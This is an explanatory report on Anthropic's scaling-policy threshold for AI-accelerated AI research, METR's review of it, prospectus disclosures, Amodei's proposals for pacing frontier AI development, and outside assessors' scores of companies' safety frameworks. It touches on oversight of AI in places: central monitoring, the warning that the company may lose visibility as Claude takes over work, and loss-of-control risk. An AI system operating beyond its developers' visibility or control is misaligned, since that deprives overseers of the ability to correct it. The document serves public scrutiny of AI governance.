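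Anthropic expressed more doubt about that pace in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

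The evaluator METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

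In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean scaling up 9¹·⁹⁷, or about 76-fold, in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. Anthropic's public wording was therefore defensible, but readers could not have known from it that one estimate was within 2 percent of the threshold.

If Anthropic had concluded in August that its models crossed the threshold, any report too heavily redacted for the public to judge would have needed an outside review. METR reviewed the section anyway. It had also reviewed the equivalent section of the February report, and in May it published an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make (METR, 2026).

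### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review was part of a larger investigation described in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

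METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the policy's example, the ends of that interval would correspond to yearly scale-ups of 27-fold and about 470-fold. The data are therefore consistent with Anthropic being well short of the threshold or far past it.

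Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Under the policy, automation need only "plausibly" account for much of a doubling, and more acceleration need only seem likely, so the main uncertainty is whether the rate had doubled.

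Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). This is a reasonable reading of a central estimate of 1.9, although the wide range is also consistent with the opposite conclusion. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work.

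Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, since publishing the methods behind a speed-up could help other developers achieve it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for the access, and suggested that Congress demand the full report. Even the full report might not settle the question, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

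### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic disclosed in the paperwork for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It filed the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and amended it twice. Zinner compared how the three versions dealt with acceleration.

- 26 October: Anthropic warns that it may not recognise a significant acceleration until after it has happened.
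- 2 November: it says that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it has not designated any current model as exceeding it. It adds that it has failed to notice an acceleration in time before.
- 10 November: it says that it has met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The sentence about current models is gone.

On 9 November, a day before the last of these filings, Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The report is compatible with the filings because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

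Counting expectations makes sense for a warning threshold because benchmarks measure finished models, and by the time they show faster progress, the research behind it is months old. The prospectus likewise describes much of the evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". But a forecast is harder for outsiders to dispute than a test score, and Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss.

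Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. The news may have appeared first in the registration statement because investors can sue over material misstatements in that document. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not require Anthropic to announce such a determination when it makes one.

The prospectus also describes faster AI research as something Anthropic needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The threshold, a danger sign in Anthropic's safety policy, is therefore close to a business target in its prospectus. This does not make the determination dishonest. If anything, Anthropic had reason to tell investors about the acceleration but keep it out of the policy,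 and it still applied the policy's own term.

### What the policy required

Most of the duties Anthropic attaches to the threshold apply to models that cross it. On 10 November the company had met the threshold but had not identified a model that crossed it, so few of those duties took effect.

Outside review was still not required, because that rule applies only when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Appendix A's promises to delay also cover a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which may well describe its position in November. But they apply only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its rivals have shown that they can contain the risk, and neither condition was evidently met.

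Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. If it had made such a determination on 10 November, the analysis would have been due by 10 December. A determination about expected models does not trigger this deadline.

The policy lists things that Anthropic "will" do at the threshold, including ambitious security projects, central monitoring of AI development and systematic alignment tests. According to a footnote, however, the list summarizes commitments made elsewhere and does not describe "any separate or additional plans". The main items are roadmap goals that Anthropic does not consider binding.

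Central monitoring was not due until 1 January 2027. It is particularly relevant because the prospectus warns that Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes over more of the work.

Anthropic's one remaining firm duty is to publish its next Risk Report within six months of the last, by mid-February 2027. In it, the company must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and, if so, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry.

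Suppose that in January Anthropic starts internally using a model that doubles the pace of its research. Anthropic would have to publish an analysis within 30 days and cover the model in its next report. If it redacted that report heavily, it would have to show an outside reviewer a nearly complete version. Unless one of its two promises to delay applied, Anthropic could keep using the model throughout, even if the reviewer thought the risk was too high.

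Version 2.2 would have required much more. A model that crossed its similar threshold for dramatic acceleration needed security designed to prevent theft by states, and the old pause commitment applied if that security was missing. Anthropic removed this requirement less than nine months before announcing that it had met the threshold. The timing supports the critics who thought the company was withdrawing a promise shortly before it became burdensome, although even the old requirement would not have applied until such a model existed.

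The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review at any time, so its independence matters more under this policy than before. According to the Anthropic prospectus, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees acting together can overrule it.

Anthropic did not respond to the determination by rewriting the policy, which was still at version 3.4 on 2 December.

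### What Anthropic did

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive described several voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He presented them as first steps towards following legislation he was proposing, and said that no incident had prompted the delay in training.

| Step | Details | Did the policy require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee; promised in September and since begun | No. It requires a yearly outside review of procedure and, in some cases, of Risk Reports |
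| Delay in pretraining | Training of the next model starts at least six weeks late, in January, to improve security and alignment; smaller-scale research continues | No. It says only that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |
| Pause in general release | No general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Only if the filters had become weaker than the protections it promises to maintain |
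| Waiting period | A 14-day wait before each new frontier model is available for capabilities research, as an experiment | No |

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. A company that delays it loses time against its rivals and may have to use expensive chips for less valuable work. The release pause also has a commercial cost, especially for a company about to sell shares.

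These steps go further than Anthropic's prospectus had suggested. In October, Mowshowitz read it as saying that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic was delaying a major training run without an industry-wide slowdown.

None of the four steps is in the policy, however, so Anthropic could end any of them without amending it. Amodei wrote that the company hopes to formalise them over time. Until then, anyone trying to hold Anthropic to the 14-day wait can cite only an essay that describes the wait as an experiment.

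The embedded evaluators could go further than METR did in its autumn investigation. METR had exceptional access to data, but Lorica notes that it could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. An evaluator with an employee's access could look for problems that the company had not thought to document. How much the public learns will still depend on who controls the redactions.

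### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The gap between six weeks and three days arises partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods and then train a better model than they would have in November. The other reason is that other developers carry on as before.

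The waiting period has a greater effect, if Anthropic maintains it, because a company that uses each new model to build the next one faster loses two weeks with every generation. The group estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

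These numbers come from one group's model of a process that nobody has yet observed in full, and the group describes the uncertainty as high. They also measure only the delay to capabilities. Anthropic said it was postponing the run to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of useful work on those could reduce risk even if the postponement barely changed when the dangerous model arrived. The embedded evaluators might be able to establish whether Anthropic did useful work.

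The deeper disagreement is over how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are probably necessary, far longer than America's lead over China. The group would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown.

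A series of short delays could give safety work enough time to keep up if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, any delay one company could sustain would be far too short.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind the measures. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic leads the industry and rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers, but he concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify accelerating the race.

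Mowshowitz has been kinder about Anthropic's disclosures, admitting in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having been wrong to doubt the value of periodic Risk Reports, because Anthropic used the August one to reveal alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

### Amodei's case for pacing by law

Amodei first argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers had to slow capability improvements so that risk prevention could keep up. He proposed embedding evaluators at every company, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace, and coordinating with China while continuing export controls.

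In November, Amodei turned this into five elements of a possible American law:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" stops companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency can extend the wait.
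5. The government can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

A law would address Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the pause commitment, because a company that stopped would no longer hand the lead to less careful American rivals, but it would not bind developers in other countries. The speed limit also requires a judgement about which models are "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid it by making many small improvements. In its estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait, the AI Futures Project generously assumes that the wait would cover every one of these improvements.

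Lifland supports the first three elements and agrees that the government should be able to block models, even though disputes over its decisions seem unavoidable. But the group would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research than make permission depend on proof of safety. Mowshowitz endorses two further conditions in the essay, which would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and allow companies to be sued for harm even if they comply.

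Others doubt that Amodei should have much say in the matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown could preserve its lead. The November proposal partly addresses this objection because it would give the government the power to block models, including Anthropic's.

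It is also a change from the company's position in the summer. According to *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), a digest of policy news, a draft bill by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would have let the government go to court to block models. In late July, Anthropic wanted disclosure requirements instead, and its objections helped stall the bill. Two days before the bill stalled, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had asked the government to pace automated AI research.

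## How outside assessors scored the frameworks

Several outside assessors have compared the frameworks, and they often disagree because they measured different things. METR recorded which elements each text contains. The French nonprofit SaferAI scored the texts against a long list of criteria. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts for letter grades, and Zhu compared each version of a framework with the one before it.

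### Counting shared elements

METR first described what the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common in August 2024. By December 2025 there were twelve frameworks, and METR checked each for nine elements. All twelve included deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a policy on updates. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Only seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full abilities in tests. A company that doesn't do this can easily mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

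METR did not score the frameworks, and neither did *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson of the UK AI Security Institute. Anyone can check a count like METR's against the texts, but weak and strong provisions count equally in it. For example, all twelve frameworks have some form of accountability, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave seven of them zero for internal audit.

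### SaferAI's percentages

In its first ratings, published in October 2024, SaferAI gave six companies scores out of five for their attempts to attack their own models, threat analysis and safeguards. According to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, xAI scored zero, Meta and Mistral were also rated "very weak", OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and Anthropic scored highest. By July 2025, SaferAI had switched to percentage scores based on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

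Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, applied 65 criteria to all twelve frameworks. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions. A company gets 0 percent on a criterion its framework does not mention and 100 percent on one where the text is exemplary. A commitment worded "may consider" scores lower than one worded "will". One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three dimensions, and two more checked the results for consistency.

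| Company (scores in percent) | Governance | Safeguards | Identifying risks | Analysis and thresholds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 41 | 26 | 21 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 38 | 32 | 28 | 33 |
| G42 | 38 | 24 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
| Meta | 15 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 11 | 27 | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| xAI | 16 | 5 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
| Median of all twelve | 20 | 21 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
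| Best score on every criterion | 75 | 54 | 47 | 28 | 51 |

Microsoft and Amazon scored 18 percent, Nvidia 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. (The paper's discussion gives slightly different governance scores from its tables, such as 39 for OpenAI and 42 for G42.)

The totals are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. As the last row of the table shows, a company that copied the best text on each criterion from its peers would score 51 percent, nearly three times the median, so companies could promise much more without writing anything new. But the best text on 24 of the 65 criteria comes from companies outside the leading five, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

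G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI, which sets the test, helped write the company's framework. The researchers disclose this in a footnote. SaferAI's help doesn't show that they favoured G42, but it gave the company an obvious advantage.

### When the score changes and the text does not

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings than in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google. Between the two ratings, SaferAI stopped giving credit for research papers and reports on individual models and assessed only the frameworks. Google publishes a good deal of safety research but makes few firm commitments, so this change was likely to lower its score. The drop is therefore weak evidence that Google's policy had become worse.

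A scoring sheet that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025 allows a closer comparison, because it has the same structure and numbering of criteria as the December study. These are the scores for identifying risks:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | Change in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 27 | 32 | No new version |
| Meta | 33 | 23 | Version 1.1 issued in mid-July |
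| xAI | 5 | 22 | Finished framework replaced the draft |

OpenAI's case is the clearest. The classification of known risks counts for 40 percent of this dimension. In July, OpenAI got 50 percent for covering the known risks and 10 percent for justifying what it left out, an average of 30. In December, Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 63 percent for the classification. At the July weights, that increase should have raised the dimension score by 0.4 × 33, or about 13 points. The score rose by only 5, so lower marks on the other criteria must have reduced it by about 8.

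OpenAI had not issued a new version in the meantime, so either the scorers read the same text differently or they changed the weights. Five points on one dimension change the total by just over one point, so the one-point leads of Anthropic over OpenAI and Meta over Google DeepMind mean little.

xAI's text did change. Its new framework set out the steps by which someone might make a biological weapon with a model's help, and Stelling and colleagues called this the best example in the industry. Yet xAI's total slipped from 18 percent in SaferAI's July ratings to 16 percent. A gain of 17 points in one dimension and a lower total imply a combined loss of about 25 points in the other three. The researchers trace part of that loss to a promise in the February draft, to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards, which is missing from the August text.

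### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's first AI Safety Index, in 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got a C and the other five got D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The index grew to seven companies in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026.

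For the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave seven experts evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. The indicators in that domain come from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, but the experts decided the grades. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

The overall grade is the average of the six domains, so it measures more than a company's framework. It also depends on benchmark results, military work and the treatment of whistleblowers. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

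| Company | Framework grade, July 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | B- | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D+ | D | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI an overall score of 2.31, a C+. Seven months later OpenAI scored 2.28, a C, because C+ starts at 2.3. The 2026 report lists this second grade as C in its table and C+ in its text.

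The framework grades are harder to explain, because the four companies that improved over the year are the same four that the panel accused of retreating from their promises to pause. Anthropic's framework rose from a C+ in December 2025 to a B- after the company removed its pause commitment, although one reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". A reader who looked only at the grades would not have guessed the retreat that Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

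The reviewers may have thought that Anthropic's additions outweighed the loss. They praised its definitions, risk tiers and threat analysis, and credited its outside reviews of Risk Reports. A new member had also joined the panel and may have graded more generously than the others. Outsiders can't check this, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and not every reviewer graded every domain. OpenAI's framework grade rose too, although its framework had not changed. The panel may have counted its separate document on legal duties, which OpenAI published in May 2026.

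xAI's D is only one step above the D- that the panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework at all. Even that grade was soon out of date. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, four weeks before xAI's revision removed both of its numerical limits.

### Different verdicts on the same framework

Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a site run by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The Future of Life Institute also rated Google higher overall. Stelling and colleagues say that they scored only what a framework promises, and that Meta was more explicit about threats and about monitoring models after release. The other two assessors also counted work such as research and reports on individual models, where Google does better.

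Assessors also disagree about which companies have committed to halting development. METR counted Google among the companies with conditions for halting development and left xAI out. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50 percent for its policy on halting, the same as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and gave Google no more than 25 percent. They cite the statement in xAI's framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which they call heavily hedged. A score of 50 percent seems generous, since the statement doesn't commit xAI to anything. METR was recording whether a condition for halting development existed, and a statement about shutting down a system isn't necessarily such a condition.

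Some disagreements come from reading only part of a revision. Stelling and colleagues list five changes in version 3.0 of Google's framework that lowered its scores, including new wording on marginal risk. They don't list the removal of Google's clause allowing it to apply its framework less strictly if competitors didn't apply theirs strictly. A reviewer for the 2026 index mistakenly attributed such a rule to "all the developers" nine months after Google had deleted its own, though Google can still take rivals' models into account.

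The Future of Life Institute and the two researchers at GovAI read Anthropic's version 3.0 in much the same way, but they disagree about whether a promise is worth keeping on paper when the company will probably not honour it. The Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse its retreat from its promise to pause, while the GovAI researchers preferred that it drop the promise openly.

### How a score can miss the loss of a clause

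Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the pause commitment. Halting development is one of their 65 criteria, and Anthropic got 50 percent on it. If all the criteria counted equally, losing those marks would lower Anthropic's overall score of 34 by less than one point.

The criteria don't count equally, but this criterion can have only a limited effect on Anthropic's overall score. It belongs to the dimension on analysis and thresholds, which makes up a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 21 percent on that dimension, which added about five points to its overall score. Without those points, it would have scored 29 percent overall and still come second.

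Scoring frameworks on their text also rewards companies for what they say about themselves. Amazon's framework, which spends nearly three pages on security and names particular encryption standards, got the highest mark for protecting models, 74 percent. xAI got 50 percent for the attitude of its leadership, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a commitment is present and cannot judge its quality. A company that set its danger threshold far too high could score as well as one that set it sensibly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly notes that the index's grades do not certify how safely any model performs.

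Such scores are still useful for finding gaps. No company's framework set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Eight of the twelve scored zero on looking for unidentified dangers. These findings don't depend on small differences in assessors' judgement, and a company could act on them.

### Objections to the gradings

Scores based on published frameworks can underrate a company whose practices are better than its documents. Stelling and colleagues accept this, and also that a company with a good framework but poor practices would score too high. They respond that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, and that outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of company apart without independent audits. Wang and colleagues gave a similar response when they scored compliance with the White House commitments.

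The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, argued in 2025 that fixed thresholds, the sort of rule scorers favour, could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues reply that this may call for coordination between companies. The objection gives a company reason to want such coordination, but a conditional promise is still weaker than an unconditional one, and the scorers were trying to measure strength.

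Cohere could object to its score on more specific grounds. It wrote that it left loss of control out of its framework because it considers the research on how such harm would arise immature. Stelling and colleagues still gave it no more than 10 percent for justifying what it excluded. They may have found the reason weak, but most companies gave no reason at all.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose of the first index "is not to shame anybody". The institute invites companies to supply non-public evidence. Five of the nine companies answered its 2026 questionnaire. xAI, which had answered the previous one, did not.

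### Comparing one version with the next

Zhu avoided some of these problems by tracing each commitment from one version of a framework to the next and checking whether the company's own account of the revision identified the change. The last column below gives the share of changes that a reader could not clearly identify from that account, including those where the company mentioned the subject but not what happened to the commitment.

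| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

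In the eight revisions for which companies published an account of what changed, they did not clearly announce 64 percent of the changes. The figure falls to 30 percent if mentioning the general subject counts as announcing a change. Companies did not clearly announce 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. For instance, OpenAI promised in the beta version of its framework to "continue to enable external research and government access", and the change log for version 2 does not mention that this became discretionary.

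Zhu does not infer that companies left changes out of their change logs to hide them, since the people who write the logs may be more interested in reporting what they added. But the omissions matter for every other assessor, because anyone who scores only the latest text takes each unannounced change as the new starting point. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. Neither California nor the European Union now requires this.

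The figures on announcements are the least reliable part of the study. Two other AI models recoded a sample and largely agreed with Zhu about which commitments had become weaker. Their agreement with Zhu on whether the company had announced a change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, mostly because they distinguished full from partial announcements differently. All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude. There is no obvious sign that this helped Anthropic, whose version 3.0 weakened more commitments than any other revision in the study.
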